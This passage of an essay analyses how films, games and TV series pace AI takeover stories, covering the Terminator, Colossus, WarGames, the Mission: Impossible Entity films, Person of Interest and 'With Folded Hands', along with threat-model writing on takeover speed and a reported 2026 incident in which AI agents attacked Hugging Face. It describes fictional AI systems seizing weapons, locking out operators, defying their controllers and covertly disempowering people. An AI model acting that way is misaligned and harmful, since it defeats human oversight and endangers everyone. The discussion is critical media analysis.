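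In *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a game by the Dutch studio Guerrilla, nobody survives in the ordinary sense. In late 2064 a group of military robots stops obeying its owner. The robots can build copies of themselves and turn living matter into fuel, and nobody can break their encryption in time. The scientist Elisabet Sobeck works out that they will strip the Earth of life in a little over a year, and by early 2066 they have almost done so. They wipe out humanity far more completely than Skynet does, though they aren't superintelligent or driven by hatred of people.

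Sobeck's response is an automated system that will spend decades finding the shutdown code, restore plants and animals, and raise new humans from stored embryos. The military arms civilians and tells them that her project is a weapon that will save them, when in fact they are fighting and dying so that it can be finished. They cannot save their own world, but the time they gain can affect whether another one follows.

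The player arrives nearly a thousand years later as Aloy, a hunter in a tribal society among the ruins, and pieces the story together from recordings and documents. The extinction has already happened when the game opens, so the suspense comes from what Aloy will discover. She also has a fight she can win, against a part of Sobeck's system that is trying to reactivate the old robots. Guerrilla could devote much of the story to a complete and fairly quick catastrophe because the player had something else to fight for.

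### Could people hold out for thirty years?

The usual objection to Skynet's long war is that a sufficiently capable system would not leave anyone to fight it. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) compare a superintelligence facing humanity to a chess grandmaster playing a novice, except that a novice can study and improve, while people could not hope to catch up. They cite scenarios by the physicist Max Tegmark in which a single entity takes control of the Earth in days. They don't endorse the fear themselves, and think people worry too much about such threats, partly because of Skynet. If the comparison holds, the weakest point in the films is Skynet's tactics. A machine able to invent time travel ought to find something deadlier than armed robots, such as an engineered disease, and use it before people knew they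 were under attack.

One reply is that a computer network would depend on people for longer than such a quick strike allows. It needs electricity, spare parts and new chips, which in turn require mines, refineries, ports and millions of workers. A nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would wreck much of that industry. A system that understood this would have reason to wait until robots could replace the workers, but that might take years, and people might discover its plans in the meantime. Skynet strikes twenty-five days after going online because its operators are about to switch it off. An early, unprepared strike would explain fairly well why so many people survive.

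A system might also lack the means to strike at all. Agar and Vilaça point out that the launch codes for America's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to appear in the web text from which language models learn, and that models are some distance from being able to infer them from the behaviour of the few people who know them. This is a fair reason not to expect a chatbot to become Skynet, but Skynet never had to steal a code because the government had put it in charge of the missiles. How complete a first strike could be depends on how much control people have already given the system, as well as on how intelligent it is.

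These replies make survivors believable, but they do much less to make a thirty-two-year war believable. Skynet would depend most on human industry just after the strike, so the resistance should have its best chance then and a worse one every year as automated factories build more machines. The films reverse this order. Reese describes humanity as close to extinction in the camps until Connor teaches people to fight back, and the resistance wins in 2029, when Skynet has better robots than ever. For the war to last that long, the machines must spend decades strong enough to avoid defeat but too weak to win. Human insurgencies sometimes last for decades, but their opponents usually want a living population to govern and have voters or allies who tire of the fighting. Skynet is trying to kill everyone and has no voters to pressure it to stop.

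Long survival is more plausible than long resistance. Eden reports that in nearly all serious arguments about superintelligence, the danger is indifference rather than a robot uprising. An indifferent system would have no reason to search mountains and islands for the last few families unless it wanted something there. The robots in *Horizon Zero Dawn* run on living matter, so nobody outside a sealed bunker outlasts them. A system that needed only power stations and metal might leave scattered communities alone for generations. Those communities would have no realistic chance of changing the outcome, so they would not be contesting it, and a film about them would need a different plot from *The Terminator*.

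## Colossus, WarGames and Mission: Impossible: takeover against a deadline

In the first *Terminator* films, time travel carries the war against the machines back to the years before they strike. Other films about AI set the struggle before the loss of control without using time travel, and give the characters a deadline to prevent it. Hollywood was using deadline plots like these long before it made films about computers.

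### What a deadline does in a film

In *The Classical Hollywood Cinema* (1985), Bordwell, Staiger and Thompson studied a sample of one hundred Hollywood films dating from no later than 1960. More than three quarters contained at least one clearly stated deadline. A line of dialogue, a shot of a clock or cutting between two places can establish a deadline.

In their account, a deadline ties loose events together by limiting the time in which causes can have their effects. In *Uncertain Glory* (1944), the Gestapo will shoot a hundred hostages unless a saboteur surrenders within five days, and a French detective tries to persuade a convict to pose as the saboteur. The convict quarrels with him, falls in love and tries to escape. Each of these events matters because it affects whether the convict will give himself up in time.

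The deadline also justifies the length of the story. The events, rather than the storyteller, seem to determine how long the action lasts, and viewers find it natural that the film spends its time on whether the characters will meet the deadline.

Bordwell quotes an example from Alfred Hitchcock that clearly shows the effect on suspense. Two people chat at a table with a bomb underneath it. If the audience doesn't know about the bomb, the explosion is a brief surprise. If the audience knows that it will go off at one o'clock and can see a clock showing a quarter to, the dull conversation becomes suspenseful. In the economists' model of suspense, these viewers know when their beliefs about the outcome may change sharply.

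Most deadlines cover only a few scenes. Bordwell (2007), in *Anatomy of the Action Picture*, calls a deadline "virtually mandatory" at the climax and traces the device through *Mission: Impossible III* (2006). The villain gives Ethan Hunt forty-eight hours to find a mysterious object in exchange for his wife's life. During the search in Shanghai, Hunt has two hours left. At the climax, with an explosive capsule in his head, he has perhaps four minutes. The film covers the forty-eight hours in less than an hour, so it skips most of that time between scenes, but the last four minutes can play in close to real time.

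A deadline plot can therefore include a long catastrophe if its last stage is short. Writers can also add a deadline to almost any story. Bordwell and his co-authors joke that a Hollywood remake of *L'avventura*, Michelangelo Antonioni's film about a woman who vanishes and is never found, would have someone announce that her food will run out in three days.

### Four assumptions about the AI

A bomb cannot hide its timer or decide to explode early, but a capable AI might do the equivalent of both. A story in which people beat an AI to a deadline normally needs four things to be true:

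- People notice the danger while they can still act.
- They know roughly how much time is left.
- One act within their reach will stop the AI.
- The AI moves no faster than they do.

Each of these assumptions is open to doubt. Researchers who expect a fast takeoff dispute the first and the last. The second is doubtful because an AI with a plan has no reason to reveal its timetable. The third fails if the system runs in many places, as Skynet does in *Terminator 3*. A film can drop one or two of the assumptions and still work, but the writers then have to create suspense in another way.

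### *Colossus: The Forbin Project*

In Joseph Sargent's *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), adapted from a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, the American government gives a supercomputer control of its nuclear missiles. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has put it inside a mountain with its own reactor and a radioactive moat, so neither enemies nor its owners can reach it. The last chance to stop Colossus with a single act comes just before it goes into service, when the president still thinks it is the perfect defence.

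Colossus immediately detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. According to Polster and Ross in *Colossus-the Forben Project (1970)*, the two machines begin talking about 27 minutes into the film. They start with the multiplication table, quickly reach trigonometry and calculus, and soon move beyond what any human can follow. The American and Soviet leaders cut the link. Each machine then launches a missile at the other's country, and the leaders hurriedly restore the link. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town.

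Probably less than an hour passes between the launch and the surrender. Strictly speaking, the takeover takes no time if nobody could switch Colossus off after its activation, because people had then passed the point of no return before it made its first move for control. The characters do not know this, so they keep fighting for most of the film's remaining 70 minutes or so.

Their best plan, replacing the missiles' detonators with fakes, is expected to take three years. The writers shorten this by having Colossus order both governments to re-aim their missiles at the countries it does not yet control, which gives technicians a reason to open the missiles much sooner. Meanwhile, programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, but it detects them and has them shot. At the end, Colossus reveals that it also knew about the fake detonators, and explodes two missiles to prove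 it. The story appears to cover weeks or months rather than three years.

Colossus sets the deadlines in this struggle, each with a threat attached, and people meet them by obeying. None of them is a deadline for saving the world. TCM's *The Forbin Project* includes part of Colossus's final broadcast, which offers humanity a choice between obeying and dying. Forbin's last word is "Never!", but he has no plan left. Jones returned to the struggle in a sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later.

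The film is less consistent about the machine's speed. After the leaders cut the link, Colossus looks for another route to Guardian, and a wall display lights up each segment it tries. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Routing Board* (2019) points out that each segment stays lit for nearly a second, although even 1960s telephone switches worked much faster. A realistic search would be over before Forbin could explain it. Sargent slowed Colossus to human speed for this scene, even though it had gone from multiplication to incomprehensible mathematics a few minutes earlier.

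Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* finds the machine very believable, with the major exception that its designers made it impossible to unplug. *Colossus*, an essay on the University of Southern California's Scalar platform, finds the president "bizarrely complacent" about handing over the missiles. The designers left out an off switch because an enemy who found one could disable America's nuclear deterrent, but this protection against the Soviet Union also makes Colossus dangerous to everyone.

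### *WarGames*

John Badham's *WarGames* (1983) has a visible countdown, and the heroes fail to beat it. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for computer games, breaks into WOPR, a military supercomputer that simulates nuclear war. He starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War and hangs up, but the machine keeps playing. When he later questions it, it gives him the time remaining, a little over two days. WOPR has no plan to rule anyone and no reason to hide its schedule from an opponent in a game. This gives the writers a plausible way to reveal the deadline.

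By the climax, officers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, believe that Soviet missiles are coming. Lightman and WOPR's designer, Stephen Falken, help persuade them that the attack is simulated. When three bases that should have been hit report no damage, NORAD prepares to call off its counter-attack. WOPR then locks the staff out and starts searching for the launch code so it can fire the missiles itself. The military has already removed human crews from the launch process, so nobody can refuse the order.

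The search appears on a large screen, where WOPR finds the ten characters of the code one at a time. This makes a good clock but a poor picture of code-breaking. With 26 letters and 10 digits to choose from, the number of possible codes is

36¹⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion

A secure lock indicates only whether a whole code is right, so a machine trying codes cannot find seven of the ten characters and then work on the rest. The people watching could estimate the average time to success but could not see how close the machine was. If the lock confirmed each character separately, WOPR would need at most 36 × 10 = 360 attempts, which would take a computer much less than a second. The film shows the code being confirmed one character at a time but makes the search last several minutes, which gives the people in the scene time to talk.

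They cannot switch the machine off either, because disabling it would launch all the weapons, according to IMDb's summary. Falken and Lightman instead make it play tic-tac-toe against itself. Two careful players always draw, and after many draws the machine begins to learn that some games have no winner. It finds the launch code before it has applied this lesson to nuclear war. It then runs through all its war scenarios, finds no winner in any, and gives control back to NORAD.

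By that point, WOPR has the code and nobody can stop it, so the deadline has passed. People survive because the machine reaches a conclusion in time. Speed usually makes an AI hard to resist, but here it helps them. A human general could not play thousands of games of tic-tac-toe and rethink nuclear strategy in a few minutes. But the rescue depends on how WOPR scores a war. A machine that counted the side with more survivors as the winner could still launch, however much it learned from tic-tac-toe.

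In both films, the characters can't switch the computer off, but in *WarGames* they find another way to stop it. *WarGames* was also far more popular, earning about $125 million on a budget of $12 million, while *Colossus* did so badly that Universal withdrew it and rereleased it under a longer title. This is weak evidence about how endings affect popularity, since *WarGames* also had a teenage hero and came out when home computers were new and exciting.

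### *Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning*

The last two *Mission: Impossible* films, both directed by Christopher McQuarrie, tell one story in 333 minutes. In *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a Russian submarine in the opening minutes. The wreck holds the Entity's original source code, and most of the film is a chase for the key to it. *The Final Reckoning* (2025) begins two months later, with the Entity taking over the nuclear arsenals of one country after another. Partway through, the American president and her advisers have three days left before it controls the remaining arsenals and launches everything.

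The technology site GadgetMatch describes the resulting dilemma in its review. The United States, one of the last countries still in control of its arsenal, could fire first at other countries' command centres to stop the Entity from using their missiles, but this would kill vast numbers of people. The president faces this choice only because the Entity has taken some arsenals but not all. If it took them all at once, the president would have nothing to decide and Hunt would have no time to reach the submarine. The partial takeover also gives the story its timetable, since officials can see which arsenals have fallen and estimate when the rest will follow.

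The story gives the Entity some reasons to be slow. Each country runs its own nuclear systems, so breaking into one does not give the Entity access to the others. It relies on human helpers, including an assassin named Gabriel and a cult whose members have infiltrated governments and the military, and people take hours or days to travel and gain access. It also needs somewhere to survive the war it is about to start, so it demands access to a digital bunker in South Africa. Launching before then might destroy the computers it runs on.

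These reasons explain a delay better than they explain why the Entity seizes arsenals one at a time. Software can copy itself, and cultists in several countries could work at the same time. The Entity could prepare all of its break-ins secretly and carry them out together, as a human military planner would probably try to do. Instead, each seizure warns the countries that still have their arsenals. The sequence makes much more sense as storytelling, because it divides one catastrophe into steps, and at each step the audience can still hope that the next arsenal will hold.

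Hunt recovers the module containing the Entity's source code from the submarine. To stop the Entity, he must connect the module to malware called the Poison Pill while his colleague Grace traps the Entity on a physical drive at the bunker. The writers link the module to the object that *Mission: Impossible III* never explained. In the final minutes, McQuarrie cuts between Hunt climbing from one biplane to another, the president's command post, and the bunker, where a nuclear bomb is counting down. The Entity gains control of the last arsenal, and Grace traps it just before it launches.

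| | *Colossus* | *WarGames* | *Dead Reckoning* and *The Final Reckoning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 100 minutes | 114 minutes | 333 minutes |
| Takeover time | Zero, or under an hour if counted to the leaders' surrender | Minutes, from the lockout to the launch code | More than two months |
| Contest time | Apparently none after activation, though people resist for weeks or months | A few days | More than two months |
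| People notice in time | No, only after activation | Yes | Yes |
| They know the time left | No | Yes, from the machine | Yes, three days |
| One act can stop the AI | No | Not by force, but a lesson works | Yes, in two coordinated parts |
| The AI is no faster than people | Only in some scenes | Only in the code search | Yes, in most of its actions |

*Mission: Impossible* has the longest takeover of the three and the most conventional deadline. Two months of gradual loss would be hard to build a film around, but a three-day limit near the end turns them into an action plot. *Colossus* comes closest to a takeover that is complete before anyone can resist, and it can fill a film because the characters take so long to accept that they have lost.

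### What Reagan and Biden took from the films

Fred Kaplan tells the story of Ronald Reagan and *WarGames* in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber conflict. Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its American release. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear missiles, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of the government's communications and computer systems.

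*NORAD · WOPR · 1983*, a fan's web page about the film, presents this as a direct chain from the viewing to a classified report, the directive and eventually the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The federal budget office had issued computer security rules to agencies in 1978, so the page goes too far in calling the directive the first American policy on computer security.

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967 about break-ins to shared computers, and according to Kaplan, the film's writers consulted him. *WarGames* therefore alerted a president to a concern that experts already had and that he might not have asked about otherwise. Kaplan's account supports the claim that the film prompted Reagan's question and that the question led to a review. It is impossible to tell whether officials would have produced a similar directive without the film,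 perhaps a year or two later. The resulting policy concerned people breaking into computers and had little to do with machines acting on their own or how quickly they might do so.

The evidence about Joe Biden comes from one witness, Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched *Dead Reckoning* with him at Camp David. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, interviewed Reed as Biden prepared to sign an executive order on AI. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

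Fortune (2023) turned this into a claim that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Reed made a weaker claim, that the film could have worried anyone who was not worried yet, and he also described a president who was already impressed and alarmed. Popverse notes that the order was months in the making and that the interview does not make clear when Biden saw the film. Biden had discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, before *Dead Reckoning* opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023.

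Boak and O'Brien also report other influences. Biden's science advisers and his cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. He saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, and learned that software could imitate a voice from three seconds of recording. The possibility of such fakes led him to prioritize labels for AI-generated material. Nobody quoted in the article links any provision of the order to the film. Showing such a link would require more specific evidence, such as a draft that changed after the weekend at Camp David or an official who remembered Biden asking for a rule because of the Entity.

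Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, recalled the president saying that the government had to move as fast as the technology or faster. The article connects this urgency with Biden's belief that Washington had dealt with social media too late. The order gave agencies between 90 and 365 days to carry out its tasks, with the earliest deadlines for safety and security. These deadlines are short by government standards but much longer than the three days in *The Final Reckoning*.

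### Warning times in July 2026

A recent incident provides real dates to compare with these plots. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

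The public therefore learned of the attack five days after it began and three days after it ended. OpenAI identified the likely source nine days after it began. If the president in *The Final Reckoning* had received her first warning after five days, her three-day deadline would already have passed. In this real incident, AI agents had finished acting before outsiders knew anything was happening, so a writer cannot take the first assumption of a deadline plot for granted.

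The dates show less about how much warning people would have of a takeover. Hugging Face knew of the attack by 16 July at the latest, but a company can detect an attack well before announcing it. People contained the incident, and it had no point of no return from which to measure the warning time. Undetected incidents also never appear in the record, so the known delays are a poor guide to the rest. People might notice an attempt on the scale of the Entity's sooner, because it would disrupt so much at once, or later, because a more capable system could hide its preparations better.

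## Person of Interest: a covert takeover told over five seasons

A television series can spend seventy hours on a takeover that a feature film has to fit into two or three, so its writers have room to show an AI gaining power one institution at a time. *Person of Interest*, which Jonathan Nolan created and CBS broadcast from September 2011 to June 2016, comes close to trying this. It has 103 episodes of about 43 minutes each, or nearly 74 hours in total.

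Before the story begins, a reclusive programmer named Harold Finch has built a surveillance system for the American government, which the characters call the Machine. It reads communications and camera feeds to predict terrorist attacks, and it also foresees ordinary murders, which the government considers irrelevant. Finch limited it because he feared what it might become. In its early years he erased its memory every midnight, and for an ordinary murder it gives him only a social security number, which may belong to the victim or the killer. In most episodes, Finch and John Reese, a former CIA officer, find the person with that number and try to prevent the crime. Their allies include Lionel Fusco, a police detective; Root, a hacker; and Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin.

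### Samaritan's rise, rule and defeat

The second season introduces John Greer, a former British spy whose private intelligence firm is trying to take control of the Machine. The series first mentions the other AI, Samaritan, in the 56th episode, more than halfway through its run. An old friend of Finch's designed Samaritan at the National Security Agency, and Congress cancelled the project when Finch finished the Machine first. Samaritan lacks the Machine's restrictions. Greer steals a copy, then acquires an advanced chip and enough generators to run it.

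Greer still needs data, so he gives a congressman stock tips in return for help getting access to government surveillance feeds. A senator agrees to a 24-hour trial. To win final approval, Greer stages a bombing in the name of an anti-surveillance group that he secretly created. At the end of the third season, Samaritan becomes fully operational and Greer asks for its commands.

During the fourth season, Samaritan rigs an election for governor of New York, crashes the stock market and experiments on the inhabitants of a small town. It refuses requests from Control, the official who nominally runs it. She hears of a plan called the Correction and expects a terrorist attack, but the plan is a list of people for Samaritan's operatives to kill. In the fifth season, Samaritan starts a deadly flu outbreak so that the authorities will require vaccination, which will let it collect everyone's DNA.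 Finch finally releases Ice-9, a computer virus that destroys Samaritan, the Machine and much of the world's computing, though a copy of the Machine survives.

| Season | Episodes | State of the takeover | Takeover is the main plot | Takeover shares the episode with another story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | Nobody mentions Samaritan | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | Greer tries to capture the Machine | 0 | 0 |
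| 3 | 23 | Theft, lobbying and activation | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 22 | Covert rule, ending with the Correction | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | Covert rule, then defeat | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 103 | | 24 | 12 |

These counts come from episode summaries, and another viewer would probably move several episodes between the last two columns. On the stricter count, the takeover is the main plot in 23 per cent of the series. Adding the shared episodes raises the figure to 35 per cent. The lower figure is about 17 hours, three times the combined length of the two *Mission: Impossible* films about the Entity.

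The story seems to keep rough pace with the broadcast dates, except that the fifth season begins moments after the fourth ends, despite the year off the air between them. On that basis, about a year passes between Samaritan's activation in May 2014 and the Correction in May 2015, when its control looks nearly complete. Greer's preparations add roughly five months, but those are a person's actions rather than an AI's. The contest, from the team's discovery of Samaritan to its destruction, lasts one and a half to two years. This is a moderate pace on Bostrom's scale, though it feels slow because so much happens out of public view.

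### Power gained in ordinary steps

The extra hours let the writers give separate episodes to steps that a film would have to combine or leave out. After the rigged election, for example, the new governor grants $12 million to an organisation that plans to give every student in New York a tablet computer. Finch and Root believe the tablets run Samaritan's software. An election upset, a grant to schools and a vaccination campaign would each look normal to anyone who didn't know what connected them.

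The makers wanted this effect. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections* (2015), Nolan asked whether people would notice if someone used their information to rearrange their lives slightly. He described the result as "a terrifying dystopia, the one you can't see". Viewers can see it because Finch's team can. A story without such characters would seem to be about local politics and public health until someone explained what was happening.

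Samaritan's rule resembles gradual disempowerment in its small steps and unaware public, but it begins with a theft and a bombing, and one system directs it throughout. The team therefore has an opponent, and at some moments a single act might have stopped the takeover. In "Death Benefit", the Machine sends them the congressman's number, and Reese concludes that it wants them to kill him before he can help Greer. Finch refuses to commit murder, so they let the congressman live. He goes ahead with the plan, and far more people die later as a result. The slow transfer of authority to Samaritan thus includes a decision that a small group must make in one night, with arguments on both sides.

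A long series also lets writers experiment with a much shorter timescale. In "If-Then-Else", Samaritan's operatives trap the team at the stock exchange, and the Machine spends a few seconds simulating possible escapes before choosing a plan with about a 2 per cent chance of survival. This is stretch on a large scale, because the simulations, with conversations, gunfights and deaths that never happen, fill most of a 43-minute episode. Many critics consider it the best of the series. The episode shows that a broadcast drama can slow an AI's thinking enough for an audience to follow it, provided that the characters' lives depend on the result.

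### Reasons not to kill the heroes

A broadcast network needs about 22 episodes a year, and most viewers expect an ending each week. In The A.V. Club's *exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world*, Nolan said that telling one continuous story at that rate uses up good material too quickly and turns a series into a soap opera. He and fellow showrunner Greg Plageman modeled the show on *The X-Files*, with a complete case most weeks and a larger story developing in the background.

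The cases continue even after Samaritan takes power. Nolan explained in Gizmodo's *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, after the third-season finale, that the team would have to defeat "an angry God" while still helping one person at a time. This arrangement makes sense under the economists' model of suspense. The audience may think Finch has little hope of beating Samaritan this year, but each week there is a new person to save, and his odds of doing that are much better. However, the takeover plot has to pause while the team deals with gangs, art thieves and jealous husbands.

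The main characters also have to survive, which is hard to make plausible when their enemy can watch every camera in New York. At the end of the third season, Root hides seven servers in Samaritan's hardware that make it ignore the team's new identities. Without this blind spot, Samaritan would find them within about a day, too soon to fill the fourth season. The writers weaken this protection gradually. Samaritan's operatives first recognise Shaw, then work out that a blind spot exists.

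Nolan also said that people could hide in a crowd. He cited a killer who phoned his victims' relatives from Times Square because everyone there had a phone, so the police could not tell which person was making the call. The example shows the limits of human investigators in about 2011. A system built to match calls to faces might not have this problem.

The series gives the humans an AI of their own, which is probably the most important reason the contest can last. Nolan thought a period of competing systems was more likely than a single intelligence absorbing the rest, since life on Earth has seldom converged in that way. His analogy makes rivalry between AIs plausible but gives little indication of how long the weaker one would survive. In the fifth season, Finch and Root set small copies of the two systems against each other, and Samaritan wins all of the tens of billions of simulated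 fights. Despite those odds, a copy of the Machine defeats a copy of Samaritan aboard a satellite in the last episode.

The writers did kill some of the main characters. Joss Carter, a detective on the team, dies in the third season, Root in the hundredth episode and Reese in the last. These deaths make the weekly dangers more believable. Shaw apparently dies in "If-Then-Else" partly because the actress, Sarah Shahi, was pregnant. To explain her long absence, the writers had Samaritan capture Shaw and put her through thousands of simulations to get her to lead it to the Machine.

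### Thirteen episodes instead of twenty-two

In the May 2015 TVLine interview, Nolan said he expected CBS to renew the series and did not plan to end it with a fifth season. CBS renewed it six days later but ordered only 13 episodes. Ratings had fallen, and ShowBuzzDaily notes that Warner Bros., not CBS, owned the series, so the network had less to gain from keeping it. According to TV Insider's *'Person of Interest' Bosses Talk Creative Freedom in the Final Season*, CBS did not confirm that the season was the last until months after production had finished. The makers had already guessed this and written an ending.

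They disagreed somewhat about how the short order affected the story. Plageman told TV Insider that a full season sometimes had too many episodes for a continuous plot, and that with fewer, "we really had license to go for it". In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets* (2016), Nolan complained that a limit from the network had prevented a fully serialized season. The episodes partly support both accounts. The takeover is the main plot in 41 per cent of the fourth season's episodes and 62 per cent of the fifth's, but the fifth still includes a case at a wedding and another about an old criminal enemy.

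The show's makers had hoped to bring back Control, the official who discovers that she is no longer in charge, but they had no room for her. She would have offered a rare view of the takeover from inside the government. Plageman acknowledged that if the show had been renewed for a sixth season, they would not have squeezed the last stage of the war into 13 episodes, so Samaritan's rule would probably have lasted longer.

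The outcome probably changed less than the pace. Nolan and Plageman said they had expected Reese to die from the beginning. TVLine raised a complaint from viewers that Finch could have mentioned the Ice-9 virus much earlier. Nolan replied that the show had introduced the idea of a doomsday virus seasons before, and that Finch held back because it would destroy the Machine and damage the world economy. That is a reasonable motive for Finch, but the delay also suited the writers, because the virus would have ended the war while they still hoped for another season.

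In TV Insider's *The 'Person of Interest' Bosses on the Series Finale's Farewells*, Nolan doubted that he and Plageman had ever considered an ending in which the whole team died. He thought an unrelentingly bleak ending would have been untrue to the series, and Plageman added that too many fans were already on edge. Both men gave these interviews to promote or explain the season, so they had reason to make the compression sound like an opportunity.

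### *Battlestar Galactica*: hours of attack, years of flight

Ronald D. Moore's *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009) puts the decisive defeat at the start. In the 2003 miniseries that opens the story, the Cylons, robots that humans built and then fought, return after forty years of silence. Some now look human, and one has used a scientist's work on the defence network to leave a way in. The human warships lose power, and nuclear attacks kill billions on twelve planets within hours. About 50,000 survivors escape in a fleet of ships, and more than seventy episodes follow their search for a new home.

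| | *Person of Interest* | *Battlestar Galactica* |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | About a year after activation | Hours, after years of secret preparation |
| Contest time | A year and a half to two years | About four years |
| Telling time for the takeover | 24 to 36 of 103 episodes | Part of a three-hour miniseries |
| Main devices | Weekly cases, a blind spot, a friendly AI | A fleet in flight, repeated attacks, a running count of survivors |

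The proportions resemble those of the *Terminator* films, with a quick strike and a long struggle, but here the struggle takes up most of the screen time. In "33", the first regular episode, the Cylons attack every 33 minutes for more than five days, and the crew cannot sleep. The attacks give the story regular deadlines, though the pursuit could in principle go on for years.

From "33" onwards, the opening titles of Battlestar Galactica usually include the number of people still alive, which falls below 40,000 by the end. Like Defoe's tables of plague deaths, the count shows a gradual decline without a scene for each death. At the end of the second season, the story skips a year in the middle of an episode, while the survivors are living quietly on a planet. The Cylons then arrive and occupy it, and the series spends several episodes on the occupation.

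### What length changes

If feature films give a distorted picture of AI catastrophe, long serials might correct it. *Person of Interest* partly supports this idea. Its writers had time to show lobbying, elections, grants, a vaccination programme and an official's slow discovery that she has no authority. *Terminator 2*, by contrast, covers the handover of military power to Skynet in one conversation.

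But the contest remained, and in some ways the extra hours made it more necessary. A network that might order another season wants an open conflict and characters viewers will return to see. A machine that has won completely leaves neither, unless the writers follow survivors elsewhere, as Moore did. The penultimate episode of *Person of Interest* devotes only part of its running time to simulations of what would have happened to each member of the team if Finch had never built the Machine and Samaritan had come to power without the Machine to oppose it.

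Two series are too few to show what most serials do, and the falling ratings of *Person of Interest* do not reliably show whether viewers wanted a slower takeover. About 13.3 million people watched the first episode when it aired and 6.5 million watched the last, but by then CBS had moved the series to a different day, kept it off the air for a year and started showing two episodes a week. A limited series would be a better test, because its writers would not need to keep a war going to get renewed. They could let the AI win halfway through and spend the remaining hours on people who never find out.

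## With Folded Hands, Player Piano and Manna: people displaced step by step

Unlike Samaritan's rise in *Person of Interest*, a story in which people lose their place to machines through thousands of separate decisions has no single system behind the change and no small team fighting it. The literary scholar Rob Nixon described the general difficulty of portraying gradual harm in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), which is about environmental damage such as toxic waste and oil pollution. This damage builds up over years, often out of sight, so many people don't think of it as violence. It has no single event to film, it seldom has one culprit, and perhaps nobody ever decided on it.

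In *The Great Derangement* (2016), the novelist Amitav Ghosh asked why so few serious novels deal with climate change. Part of his answer is almost the opposite of Nixon's. Realist novelists assume that ordinary life changes gradually, so a freak disaster looks contrived in their books. Ghosh was caught in a tornado in Delhi in 1978, when he was a student, and he has never managed to put it in a novel. He also complains that modern novels follow one person's moral adventure, while people cause and suffer climate change together.

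Nixon's difficulty and Ghosh's second complaint partly apply to automation. A layoff has a date, an employer and a person who signed the letter, so a writer can make a scene of it more easily than of a slowly poisoned river. The combined effect of many layoffs is harder to show, because ten thousand of them can change who holds power in a country without any single one looking like the cause.

### Squeezing the change into one household

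Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, follows Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop that sells humanoids, small black robots all controlled by one computer on a distant planet. Their inventor gave them a Prime Directive: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm".

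By the next evening, one humanoid has asked Underhill to sign over his property, another has served him at the drugstore, and a third has stopped him for running a red light. One of his salesmen has quit because his humanoid told him he no longer had to work. The bank has refused Underhill a loan, and a humanoid is in his house because his wife, Aurora, accepted a free trial.

Those two days fill about fifteen magazine pages, while the following weeks take about 600 words. In this summary (reprinted with the rest of the story in Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time*), the humanoids add a second storey to the house while Underhill sleeps and fit doors that he cannot open himself. They staff the bank and then bankrupt him quickly, because every judge and lawyer already has a humanoid assistant. Williamson then returns to a scene, a long conversation at dusk in which Aurora's lodger,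 Sledge, admits that he invented the humanoids and recounts sixty years of their history.

Williamson compressed the events as well as the telling. People in Two Rivers lose their work, then their property, then permission to shave. One might expect that order in a slow displacement, but here it all seems to happen within weeks, much faster than any real economy has automated. This speed is possible because the humanoids arrive as a finished product, after decades of practice on other planets.

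The compressed story keeps several of the small choices. Aurora enjoys her new hairstyle and an elaborate dinner, and cries when Underhill wants to send the humanoid away. The banker drops an old customer for one who looks more solid. Each of them behaves sensibly, but together they hand the town to the humanoids. The compression leaves out the economics. The humanoids offer a free trial and then ask for everything a person owns in exchange for their service, so no employer weighs a machine's price against a worker's wage, and nobody in Two Rivers builds the robots or gets rich from them. The takeover happens too quickly for a strike, an election or a law.

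Williamson also makes one man responsible for the harm, Sledge, who lives above Underhill's garage. Under an exception to the Prime Directive, the humanoids cannot enter Sledge's rooms or interfere with him unless he asks. He is therefore free to build a weapon against their central computer, and Underhill helps him. According to Writing Atlas' summary of the story, *With Folded Hands*, the device fails and Underhill gives in. The humanoids operate on Sledge's brain, he wakes up contented, and Underhill, afraid of the same treatment, assures them that he is happy too. Galaxy Press notes that hands held together were a sign of surrender for the Romans.

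They probably never had a chance. Sledge says that when a stranger tried to shoot him years earlier, his death would already have come far too late to stop the humanoids. The point of no return for Two Rivers therefore came long before the story begins, and the weapon keeps readers in doubt about an outcome the author has already settled.

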